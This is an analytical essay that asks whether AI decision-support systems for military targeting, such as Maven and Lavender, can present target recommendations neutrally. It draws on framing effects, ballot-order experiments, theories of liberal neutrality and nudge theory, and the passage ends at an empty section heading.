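# The argument that target recommendations cannot be presented neutrally

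## How machine-made target recommendations reach a commander

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Armed forces use such software for logistics, forecasting and wargaming and, more contentiously, for choosing what to attack. A target recommendation is a person or object the software proposes for attack, along with any score, label or evidence that comes with it. The commander, who may be a general or a fairly junior officer, is the person who approves or refuses the strike. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers argue about how far the decision remains the commander's own when software has picked the candidates and arranged them on a screen.

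Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no further human step. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish the two by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. A setting can change which category a system falls into. The US Patriot missile system leaves the engagement to an operator in manual mode but engages by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

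### From the sensor to the screen

Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into a four-phase cycle. Planners set the aims of the campaign, staff identify and list targets and match weapons to them, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Software can help in most of this work, but target recommendations are made mainly when staff identify and list targets, or during the attack when a new target appears.

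Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse. The footage goes to a computer-vision model, a program trained on many labelled images to find objects in a picture. The model detects the truck by marking off part of the frame as an object of interest, then classifies it by attaching a label such as "vehicle" or "launcher". Such models normally also attach a score for how strongly that part of the frame resembles the examples they were trained on. The score does not measure whether an attack would be lawful, and without careful testing it does not even give the probability that the label is right.

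Next the software combines the detection with other data about the same place, such as intercepted signals, radar returns and written reports. An analyst may confirm or correct the label. Some systems also compute a score that ranks the object or person by priority. Either an analyst or the software can nominate a candidate, which means placing it on a list for possible attack. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that nominates a person because data on that person's daily habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. They add that a system used for prioritisation influences which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on.

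*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of what then appears on the screen. It covers the main US platform, which the data company Palantir develops for the Pentagon, and draws on official demonstrations and unpublished company documents. The user sees a map that combines all the data feeds. Yellow boxes mark potential targets in live drone or satellite video. When the user selects a target, the software can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons to strike it, and the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches its effects in the same interface.

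Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the procedure at a Palantir event in March 2026. He narrowed a list of potential targets to one car in a car park and described the steps as "Left click, right click, left click", according to a news report that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. He told the audience that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for the same work.

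Approving a target can take little physical effort. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that a human operator can approve a target and leave the software to connect the sensor to the weapon (Rozouvan, 2026, *Special Report*). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Polly Scully, the company's UK defence lead, said that the military customer decides how much to automate, within legal limits.

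*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an early case from the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven's software picked out a vehicle that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and later told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. By this account, a person decided to strike, but would not have faced that decision if the software had not flagged the vehicle.

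### The systems in use

Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to sift drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, described its origins in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The programme's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

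Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later and help staff query the data, draft summaries and develop courses of action. In Manson's account, they speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in imagery. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the language models arrived and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also warned that staff were losing the ability to verify and cross-check at that pace.

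Maven is now close to universal in the US military. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in March that it was already in every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps announced a licence that opens the system to all its commands, including the reserves, as *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported. Many of these users will never approve a strike, since Maven also handles routine reporting and other staff work.

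The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, has been the system's largest test. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes Stanley as saying on the record that US forces used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 targets a day, with more than 1,000 on the first day. The totals count everything US forces hit in a campaign that used Maven. They do not show how many of those targets a machine first proposed or how many proposals commanders refused, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

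Officials have consistently said that humans make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that Cooper did not identify the AI systems in use. Stanley has said that the machine processes data quickly and a human applies "operational art, context, and legal intent". In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, commanders likewise say that AI may support the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, but may not control it.

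A strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war, which is still going on, and people still argue about what happened. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; Breaking Defense puts the number at 175 or more. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. As of late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry, and without them it is hard to judge whether anything about the display contributed to the error.

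Israel's best-known systems, Lavender and the Gospel, are harder to describe with confidence, because most of the detail comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender proposes people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI by philosophers and engineers, summarises the reporting on how Lavender works. The software computes a risk score for each person from patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

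According to unnamed officers, whose account Fortune (2024) relayed but said it could not verify, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and the list of potential targets at one point held as many as 37,000 people. The officers also said that intelligence staff knew the system to be about 90 per cent accurate in identifying militants. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Conversation noted that another program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when people Lavender had marked returned home.

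These claims come from Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In a passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, Abraham writes that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had selected someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the person was male.

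The Israeli military says that the output is advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It has likened the software to a glorified Excel sheet and says a human operator must approve any lethal action. Vision of Humanity describes a two-stage check. An analyst judges whether the system's report really identifies a target, and a more senior intelligence officer then confirms the strike.

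The officials and the anonymous officers agree that a person approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much scrutiny that approval involved. Even if each authorisation took 20 seconds, a spokesman can truthfully report that a human authorised every attack, and an officer can call the same procedure a rubber stamp.

### Framing, authorship and control

Framing is the way someone selects, orders, words or emphasises fixed facts. A framing effect is a change in people's decisions caused by a change in framing alone. For example, people tend to think better of minced beef labelled "75% lean" than of the same beef labelled "25% fat".

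Military staff also frame information, sometimes deliberately. According to Manson's interview with Bateman, when US personnel began sharing the locations of Russian forces with Ukraine in 2022, they called the locations "points of information", which avoided the legal term "target". The coordinates were the same under either name, so this choice of name was a frame, but it had a framing effect only if it changed what anybody did with them.

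On a targeting system, the display frames the recommendation. The display here means everything that carries a recommendation to the commander, including the list, the map, the colours, an alarm or a spoken summary. Its designers are all the people who decide how it looks, including the programmers, the ministry that writes the contract and the unit that sets the score above which a name appears. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent such harm, and so do not get them.

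A commander has authorship of a decision when it is the commander's own, made on reasons the commander has weighed. Exercising the formal power to decide does not guarantee authorship. For example, an officer who signs a stack of strike orders without reading them has very little authorship of those decisions.

The related idea of meaningful human control comes from the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons and has no single agreed definition. Roughly, it means that the people responsible for using force have enough understanding, time and power to determine what their forces strike. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that such control becomes harder to ensure as the time for reviewing intelligence shrinks. Control doesn't guarantee authorship, because a commander with ample time, good evidence and a working "refuse" button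 has fairly full control but may still approve whatever is at the top of the list.

Who makes the decision matters because both law and ethics assign it to a person. The law of armed conflict places its duties in attack on the people who plan and decide on attacks, and a program cannot stand trial. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a user who relies too heavily on a system when making legal assessments can become "a passive approver" of its recommendations. Ethically, someone who kills another person ought to have judged that the killing was justified, and ought to be able to explain why. If the commander never made that judgement, the approval does little more than put a name on the strike. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes a similar accusation about Gaza, that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible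 decisions. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, go further and argue that Lavender violates humanitarian law.

Much of this criticism concerns speed, bad data or permissive orders, which an army could in principle change without changing the display. A narrower criticism concerns how recommendations are presented. Nathan Wood and colleagues write that even when humans make the whole decision, framing effects and the way a recommendation is presented may predispose people to take the machine's assessment for granted. Wood has elsewhere discussed such tools as "will-offloading" systems. On this view, the way a machine presents targets can take the decision away from the commander who formally makes it.

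According to the argument examined here, every way of presenting a target frames it. Any list puts some candidate first, and any label describes the candidate in one way rather than another. A human intelligence officer who briefs from a paper map also frames the targets. If framing alone stopped a decision from being the commander's own, no commander, with or without a computer, would ever have made their own decision to strike.

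## What every targeting display has to choose, and why no arrangement is neutral

The argument's first premise is that no way of presenting target recommendations is neutral. Part of this is hard to dispute, because designers cannot avoid choosing an order, a wording, a colour and much else. The premise also implies that these choices change what commanders approve. Experiments on strike decisions can test that claim, which may hold for some choices and not for others.

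### A queue of five targets

An invented queue makes the choices easier to follow. Suppose software has proposed five targets to one commander.

| Target | Type | Confidence | Expected civilian deaths | Military value | Minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rocket launcher | 0.96 | 6 | 5 | 180 |
| B | Command post | 0.71 | 2 | 9 | 90 |
| C | Radar | 0.83 | 0 | 3 | 240 |
| D | Vehicle | 0.64 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
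| E | Ammunition store | 0.88 | 1 | 7 | 120 |

Confidence is the software's score for the label, from 0 to 1. Suppose these scores, unlike many real ones, match how often the labels are right, so that 96 of every 100 labels scored 0.96 are correct. Staff have estimated how many civilians each strike would kill on average and rated each target's military value out of 10. The last column gives the time left to strike.

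| Sorting rule | Order from the top |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence | A, E, C, B, D |
| Highest military value | B, E, D, A, C |
| Fewest expected civilian deaths | C, E, B, D, A |
| Least time available | D, B, E, A, C |
| Alphabetical by type | E, B, C, A, D |

Every target comes first under one of the five sorting rules, though the facts are the same under all of them. The rocket launcher is at the top when the list is sorted by confidence and at the bottom when it is sorted by civilian deaths. The vehicle, D, comes first only when the list is sorted by time. B and E both have higher confidence, higher value and fewer expected deaths, but D will drive away in ten minutes. If the commander would approve different strikes depending on how the list was sorted, that would be a framing effect.

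### The choices a designer has to make

Somebody has to decide what goes on a list before it can be ordered. Designers normally set a threshold, a score below which the software leaves a candidate out. A threshold of 0.70 removes D. A threshold of 0.80 also removes B, although B has the highest military value of the five. The threshold can also change which target comes first. In a list sorted by time, D leads if there is no threshold, B leads at 0.70 and E leads at 0.80. A commander who dislikes the order can sort the list again, but can do nothing about a target that never appeared. Removing the threshold would not help much, because detection software produces many weak candidates and these five would be lost among them. Somebody had to choose a threshold for Lavender too.

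Instead of sorting by one column, a designer may combine several into a priority score. One simple formula multiplies confidence by military value and subtracts a penalty for expected deaths:

priority = (confidence × military value) − (w × expected civilian deaths)

Here w is the number of points of military value that one civilian death cancels. If w is zero, B ranks first with 6.39 and E second with 6.16. E ranks first once w passes 0.23, and C, where a strike would probably kill no civilians, ranks first once w passes 3.67. Data about the targets can't determine w, because w expresses how much a civilian's life counts against a military gain. A designer who leaves civilian deaths out of the formula is still choosing to set w to zero.

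Category names leave room for choice because an object usually has several true descriptions. B may be both a command post and a house where officers meet. A narrower name also tends to lower the score. If the software gives "rocket launcher" 0.96, it cannot consistently give "loaded rocket launcher" a higher score, and it may give a much lower one, which could drop the target below the threshold. Some names already contain a judgement. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Software that looks for threats by tracking how people walk or behave may label a civilian a "threat" because a disability changes how they walk, if the training data included too few people with such disabilities.

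The designer must also choose a format for each score. The display can give B's confidence as 0.71, as "medium", or as a warning that 29 in 100 such labels are wrong. If the display uses words, the designer has to decide where each category begins. If "high" begins at 0.70, B counts as high along with A, and D does not, even though B's score is only 0.07 above D's and 0.25 below A's. Estimates of harm raise a similar problem, because an expected toll of two could mean that two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing twenty. A single figure hides this difference, while a full range takes more space and longer to read.

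Colours and symbols direct the eye before the commander has read anything. Maven's yellow boxes, for example, turn everything outside them into background. The designer also has to choose what each colour means. The red entry in the queue is B if red stands for high military value, but A if it stands for danger to civilians. Using identical grey symbols doesn't avoid the problem, because grey stands out against some parts of a map and almost vanishes against others.

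A display can also group targets. Cameron Stanley's demonstration of Maven included a board that sorts them into columns. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript and summary of the talk, gives the headings as "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete". Staff plan deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic ones arise at short notice. Stanley said each column produces a different type of decision-making process, so the grouping affects procedure as well as appearance. In the invented queue, D would probably be the only target in the "dynamic" column and would therefore come first there under any sorting rule. If the display instead grouped targets by place, and A and E stood in the same village, one heading could show seven expected deaths rather than six on one card and one on another.

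Software can also fill in part of the answer beforehand, as Maven does when it ranks weapons. Stanley's demonstration showed that users can adjust the ranking criteria. Maven also generates courses of action that cover the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A commander who accepts the top match has a complete plan at once, while one who wants something different has to go down the list or build it. Empty fields also have an effect, because they slow the strikes that need the most planning.

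Approving a recommendation may take more or less effort than refusing it. Rozouvan reports that a Palantir representative described to Janes a set-up in which the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot confirms the attack by releasing the missile. Suppose that on another system approval takes one click, while refusal opens a box that requires a written reason. A busy commander then has a small incentive to approve. The designer can make both take one click, but must still decide what happens if the commander does nothing. Doing nothing amounts to refusal if the request for D lapses after ten minutes, but it leaves the decision to another officer if the request is passed on.

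The first screen can't fit everything, so some facts have to go on another. Suppose B's label depends on a report that is three weeks old. The date could appear beside the label or in a file one click away. Whether anyone opens the file depends partly on how much time they have. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, Probasco (2024) describes a goal of choosing or dismissing 1,000 targets in an hour. The corps ran its exercises with a targeting cell of about 20 people, who would each have 72 seconds per target if they shared the decisions equally. Probasco also notes that Maven adapts its interface to the user's role and security clearance, so two officers looking at the same target may see different facts.

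### Displays that look neutral

Greipl argues that there is "no neutral component" in the relationship between people and decision-support systems, because people's choices shape the software and the software then shapes how people decide. She is responding to a view she attributes to some powerful AI scientists and business leaders, that algorithms can apply the law neutrally by overcoming human bias. She discusses how people build and use such systems in general and does not examine particular layouts, a few of which look like exceptions.

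Alphabetical order depends on what the designer calls each target, though it seems fair because nobody devised it with a particular target in mind. It puts the ammunition store (E) first in the queue, but if the designer calls E a "weapons depot" instead, E drops to last.

Chronological order depends on when the software detected each target, and therefore on where the sensors were pointing and which feed the software processed first. A chronological list can start with either the newest or the oldest detection.

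Somebody has to choose a map's centre, edges and zoom level. At a wide zoom, symbols that lie close together merge. Maven's users can switch types of data on and off, so somebody also has to decide which ones are on when the map opens. If a layer that shows schools and hospitals starts switched off, the commander may never think to look for them.

Even a display of raw data, without labels or scores, would require someone to choose what to show, because no commander could look at all of it. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Choosing the small part that a person will watch also frames the data, because nobody can use unwatched footage to identify a target or rule one out.

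The software could also make no recommendations. D would then probably leave before anybody noticed it, so this arrangement favours leaving D alone. It also gives more influence to the analysts who brief the commander. A system in which nobody strikes a target unless a person has found it unaided is not neutral, because it favours restraint, though there may be excellent reasons to do so.

Random order is the best candidate for a neutral arrangement because it keeps the designer's preferences out of the list. Suppose a display lists five targets, and coming first adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a commander approves a strike on a target. Each target has a one-in-five chance of coming first, so each gains 10 × 1/5 = 2 points on average. This treats the targets equally before the draw, but the commander sees only one order, in which one target gains 10 points and the other four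 gain nothing. Drawing lots changes how the advantage is assigned without removing it, and philosophers disagree about whether it relieves the designer of responsibility.

### Evidence from randomised ballots

Election officials have used random order for decades, and researchers have measured its effects. Until 1975, California put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. That year the state's Supreme Court struck down the rule and rejected alphabetical order, because both denied candidates equal protection. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, describe the lottery that the legislature set up instead. Officials put each letter of the alphabet in a capsule, shake the container and draw the letters one at a time, and the resulting order serves as the alphabet for that election.

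For statewide offices, officials then rotate the names through California's 80 assembly districts. The candidate at the top in one district moves to the bottom in the next, and everybody else moves up a place. In a race with five candidates, each would head the ballot in 16 districts. Rotation spreads the advantage of first place within a single election, which one draw cannot do. Miller (2010) points out in *Election by Lottery* that California does not rotate names in local elections. When Miller wrote, some other states still put the incumbent candidate or party first, or let a local official decide.

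In *Alphabet Soup* (2025), Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard studied 29,076 of California's local elections between 1995 and 2021. Being listed first on the ballot added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. The effect on winning is the closer parallel to a strike decision, because a commander either approves a strike or refuses it. Meredith and Salant note that the estimated advantage of being listed first was larger than the winning margin in 7 of the 59 races that Ho and Imai examined. They caution that this does not show how many results changed, since the winner may not have been the candidate listed first.

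Candidates still gained unequally under the lottery. Among non-incumbents, first place added 1.9 points to the vote share of non-white candidates and 1.2 points to that of white candidates. Freeder and colleagues suggest that voters are more likely to overlook non-white candidates when they are not listed first. Something similar could happen with targets. If first place added 18 points for an obscure target such as D and only 2 points for an obvious one such as A, random order would give D an average gain of 3.6 points and A 0.4.

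But order does not always matter. Ho and Imai analysed statewide elections from 1978 to 2002 and found that being listed first added about two points for both Democrats and Republicans in party primaries. In general elections they found no detectable effect on either major party, with an average of 0.05 points for Democrats and −0.06 for Republicans. Earlier researchers had calculated that George W. Bush gained more than nine points in California in 2000 from being listed first rather than last, a figure that the MIT Election Lab's *Ballot Order Effects* repeats. Ho and Imai attribute that result to the way officials number districts from north to south, because the rotation happened to put Bush near the top in districts with more registered Republicans. When they compared first place with all other places, the gain shrank to about one point, which they could not distinguish from chance.

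The premise should therefore be only that designers must choose an order, since that order may have no measurable effect. Ho and Imai explain the pattern with a simple model in which voters read down the ballot until the effort of considering another name outweighs the likely benefit. A party label tells most voters what they want to know, so they have less reason to settle for the first acceptable name. By this reasoning, order should matter most to a commander who has many targets, little time and little information about each. But commanders, unlike voters, are trained and answer for the results, so we cannot infer from the ballot studies how large the effect on strikes would be.

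Other parts of the layout can influence people even when the order is random. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* examines 2022 elections in which voters ranked the candidates on a grid. Specific positions seemed to matter less there, but the grid layout could lead voters to rank candidates in a geometric pattern, even when officials had fully randomised the order.

A targeting unit could copy rotation only if several people judged the same queue. Five officers, for example, might each see a different target first and then vote. There is time for that with the radar, which allows four hours, but hardly with the vehicle, which allows ten minutes. Random order might also mislead a commander. Freeder and colleagues note that on ballots that list candidates by seniority or past performance, first place signals rank or strength. The top of a target list normally signals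 priority, and a commander who did not know the order was random would reasonably read it that way.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

All of this concerns the effects of a display. Political philosophers separate effects from intentions in their long debate over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten sets out the standard definitions in *Liberal Neutrality*. A state violates neutrality of effects if its policy makes one way of life more or less successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and it does nothing to offset the difference. It violates neutrality of aim if it adopts the policy to make a particular way of life more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular way of life.

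The same definitions apply to displays. Suppose two firms each build a list that sorts targets by time available, with D at the top. One firm hopes the sense of urgency will make commanders approve more strikes. The other wants commanders to consider every target before the chance passes, and does not mind whether they approve or refuse. The lists are identical, so they have the same effects, but the first firm's aim is partial and the second's is neutral. The second firm's justification is also neutral, because it does not depend on judging D to be a better target than the others.

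The premise therefore rules out, at most, neutrality of effects. Even if every possible list influenced commanders, a designer could still choose one without trying to promote any particular strike, and could justify the choice without appealing to the merits of any target. The premise does not show that every display is biased in the sense that its designer took sides.

Defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effects only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, although the philosopher Steven Wall thinks they do so too quickly. Patten objects that this standard counts almost no policy as neutral. Even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish, and liberals don't think they owe anyone compensation for that. A strict version for targeting displays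 would have the same drawback. If hardly any display could pass, failing would not distinguish an honest display from a rigged one.

The other two standards, aims and justifications, also have problems. Officials may have several aims at once, and these are not always visible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out. Some philosophers therefore look instead at the justifications officials give in public. A display's designers may have different motives, but outsiders can inspect a written justification. However, a neutral justification can accompany treatment that favors one group. Patten imagines legislators who give one religion official status because doing so will strengthen the state's authority, without judging whether the religion is true. Similarly, a designer might put every target from one district first to balance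 the workload between officers. The reason has nothing to do with the merits of those targets, but the display still singles them out.

Under Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, a policy is neutral if it gives rival ways of life equal help or hindrance, whatever the results. If a town lets any group book a field for any team sport, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers to make up a game. A designer can follow this rule for much of a display by giving every target a card of the same size, with the same fields and the same number of clicks. But the designer can't give every target the same position, because only one can be first, and can at most give each an equal chance of being first.

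Neutrality may not always be desirable. The justification for sorting by fewest civilian deaths is not neutral, since it assumes that strikes that kill fewer civilians are better, but few people would prefer alphabetical order for that reason. Patten holds that neutrality matters because it serves some further value, so it has limits and can give way to other considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Wall with a restricted principle that the state should be neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank. Applied to the queue, this principle would not require a designer to be neutral between E and D, because E is better on confidence, value and civilian deaths, and D is better only on urgency. E and C are harder to compare because E has more than twice C's military value, but a strike on E would be expected to kill one civilian.

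### Whether a display can come close to neutral

A designer who cannot achieve neutrality might still try to approximate it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* for AI systems that discuss politics, especially large language models. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue that no system can fully achieve it. Nobody can address a political topic without taking a position, and the middle ground between left and right is itself a position. Staying out of a dispute favours whichever side is already stronger. Developers also train the models on data that people have produced and selected, and that data reflects their biases.

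Fisher and colleagues take the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" from the philosopher Joseph Raz and propose eight ways to approximate it. None of the eight meets all five of their criteria: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to choose. Each has a rough counterpart on a targeting display.

| Technique | In a political chatbot | On a targeting display | Difficulty with targets |
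|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Give no answer | Make no recommendation | Favours leaving the target alone |
| Avoidance | Give related facts without answering | Show type and location, but no score or priority | The choice of facts can still suggest an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | Show several orders, or the case for and against each strike | Takes longer to read |
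| Output transparency | Label the bias in an answer | State the sorting rule, the threshold and how many targets it removed | The order may still have its effect |
| Uniform neutrality | Give much the same answer whatever the background data | Show the same facts in the same way to every officer | Officers' roles and clearances differ |
| Reflective neutrality | Give users a system that shares their bias | Adapt the display to the commander's habits | May reinforce a tendency to approve or refuse |
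| System transparency | Describe the bias of the whole system | Publish how the layout changes approvals | Requires many trials |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer many systems that give different answers | Use several independent displays | An army may depend on one platform |

Output transparency is the easiest to transfer to a targeting display. A line above the queue could read "sorted by time available; threshold 0.70; one target removed". Fisher and colleagues warn that a label does not remove the harm in biased content. A commander who knows why B is first may still be more likely to approve B, but would at least know that a target was missing and could ask to see it.

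Pluralism could also be useful because a commander who saw the lists for confidence, military value and civilian deaths side by side would easily notice that E comes second in all three, which no single list shows. But several lists take longer to read, which matters when D allows only ten minutes, and the designer would still have to put one of them on the left.

But the analogy with political chatbots fails in an important respect. Part of the case for political neutrality is that reasonable people disagree about politics and should make up their own minds. A commander is not similarly free to decide whether a building is a hospital. Fisher and colleagues worry that a chatbot that treats opposing views equally may mislead users about how credible each view is. On a targeting display, equal prominence could make a weak case for a strike look as good as a strong one. The harm also falls on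 different people. A biased chatbot mainly affects its user's opinions, whereas a biased targeting display can harm people near the target, who never see the screen. Giving the commander more freedom does not necessarily protect them.

Approximating neutrality makes most sense for influences that have no reason behind them. If being listed first raises any target's approval rate by 10 points, a designer can try to reduce that effect, perhaps by requiring the commander to open all five entries before approving any, and then run trials to see whether it has fallen. Warnings are different because they are meant to influence the decision. A warning about nearby civilians that never changed a commander's mind would be neutral in its effects, but there would be no reason to include it.

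## The inevitability argument in nudge theory and its critics

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that because every environment in which people choose influences their choices, influence alone is no objection to designing such an environment. They applied this reasoning, which philosophers call the inevitability argument, to lunch counters and pension plans. The argument about targeting displays depends on the same inference. If every display influences the commander, it may seem pointless to object that a particular display does so. The objections to Thaler and Sunstein therefore also apply to the argument about displays, as do the attempts to answer them.

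### The cafeteria

In *The Cafeteria*, the introduction to their book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) describe a fictional experiment run by Carolyn, an imagined director of food services for a large city's schools. She has dozens of cafeterias display the same dishes in different ways. Some put desserts first and others put them last, and some put French fries at eye level while others put carrot sticks there. Carolyn finds that she can raise or lower the consumption of many items by as much as 25 per cent just by moving them.

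Carolyn then has to decide how to arrange the food. She could try to make the students best off, choose the order at random, try to match what students would choose on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make the students best off. A random order is neutral in a sense, but it would lead students at some schools to eat less healthily than students at others. Matching what students would choose on their own may be impossible, however respectful it sounds, because she now knows that their choices depend on the order.

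In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) take their main evidence from workplace pensions, citing a study in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employees joined automatically unless they opted out. An employer can't avoid setting a default, because an employee who never returns the form must be either enrolled or left out. Requiring everyone to answer yes or no isn't neutral either. It produces more enrolment than an opt-in plan and less than automatic enrolment, and many employees would rather not have to decide. Since every rule alters choices, Thaler and Sunstein see no reason to call only one of them meddling. In a longer article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) call the position that there should be no such influence "a literal nonstarter".

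Thaler later extended the point to plain information. Replying to the critic Glen Whitman in Cato Unbound's *The Argument Clinic*, he discussed a sign beside a dangerous river. Somebody must decide what to put on the sign, and putting up no sign is also a decision. Sticking to the facts doesn't determine the content, because a stated risk of 0.000017 per cent and a picture of corpses can both be accurate.

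Thaler and Sunstein argue that since somebody has to choose an arrangement, nobody can object to one merely because it influences people, and the designer should pick the one that leaves people best off. The second conclusion needs its own argument, because a manager could accept that influence is unavoidable and still prefer to maximise profit.

### Four claims about what is inevitable

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, complain that defenders of nudging have said almost interchangeably that nudging, paternalism and choice architecture are inevitable. The claim that influence is inevitable is a fourth, and the four differ in what a cafeteria manager would have to do to avoid what is said to be inevitable.

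| Claimed to be inevitable | What it means | Can the manager avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The surroundings affect what people choose | No |
| Choice architecture | Someone arranges the surroundings knowing how this will affect choices | Yes, if the manager does not know the effects |
| Nudging | Someone steers people for their own benefit, in a way they can easily resist | Yes, for example by moving the desserts so far away that fetching one is a nuisance |
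| Paternalism | Someone steers people for their own good | Yes, by maximising profit or drawing lots |

Thaler and Sunstein's short paper shows how easily the claims can be confused. They define a paternalistic policy as one selected with the goal of making people better off by influencing their choices. Later they write that paternalism, "in the form of effects on individual choices", is often unavoidable, which leaves out the goal. A manager who puts desserts first because the fridge is at that end affects what people eat without trying to improve their lives. An essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* uses behavioural science against its promoters, arguing that advocates who describe paternalism as inevitable exploit people's tendency to accept whatever description of a situation they receive.

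Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, also use "choice architecture" in a wider sense, for the context in which people decide, whether or not anybody planned it. They keep "nudge" for a deliberate intervention on that context. Choice architecture in this wide sense is certainly inevitable, but that adds nothing to the claim about influence. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, insists that nobody can wish choice architecture away, but most of his examples, such as shop layouts and menus, show only that it is inevitable in this wide sense. He also accepts that designers can aspire to some kinds of neutrality, for instance between religions or political views.

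On a targeting display, too, some of the four claims can be true without the others. A programmer who sorts a list alphabetically without thinking about it may influence officers but has not knowingly steered them. A ministry that puts the least harmful strikes first so that officers will prefer them is steering, but not paternalistically, since it wants to protect the people near the target. The difficulty of designing a neutral display shows at most that influence is inevitable, and someone can accept that and still object to deliberate steering.

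### Influence that nobody planned

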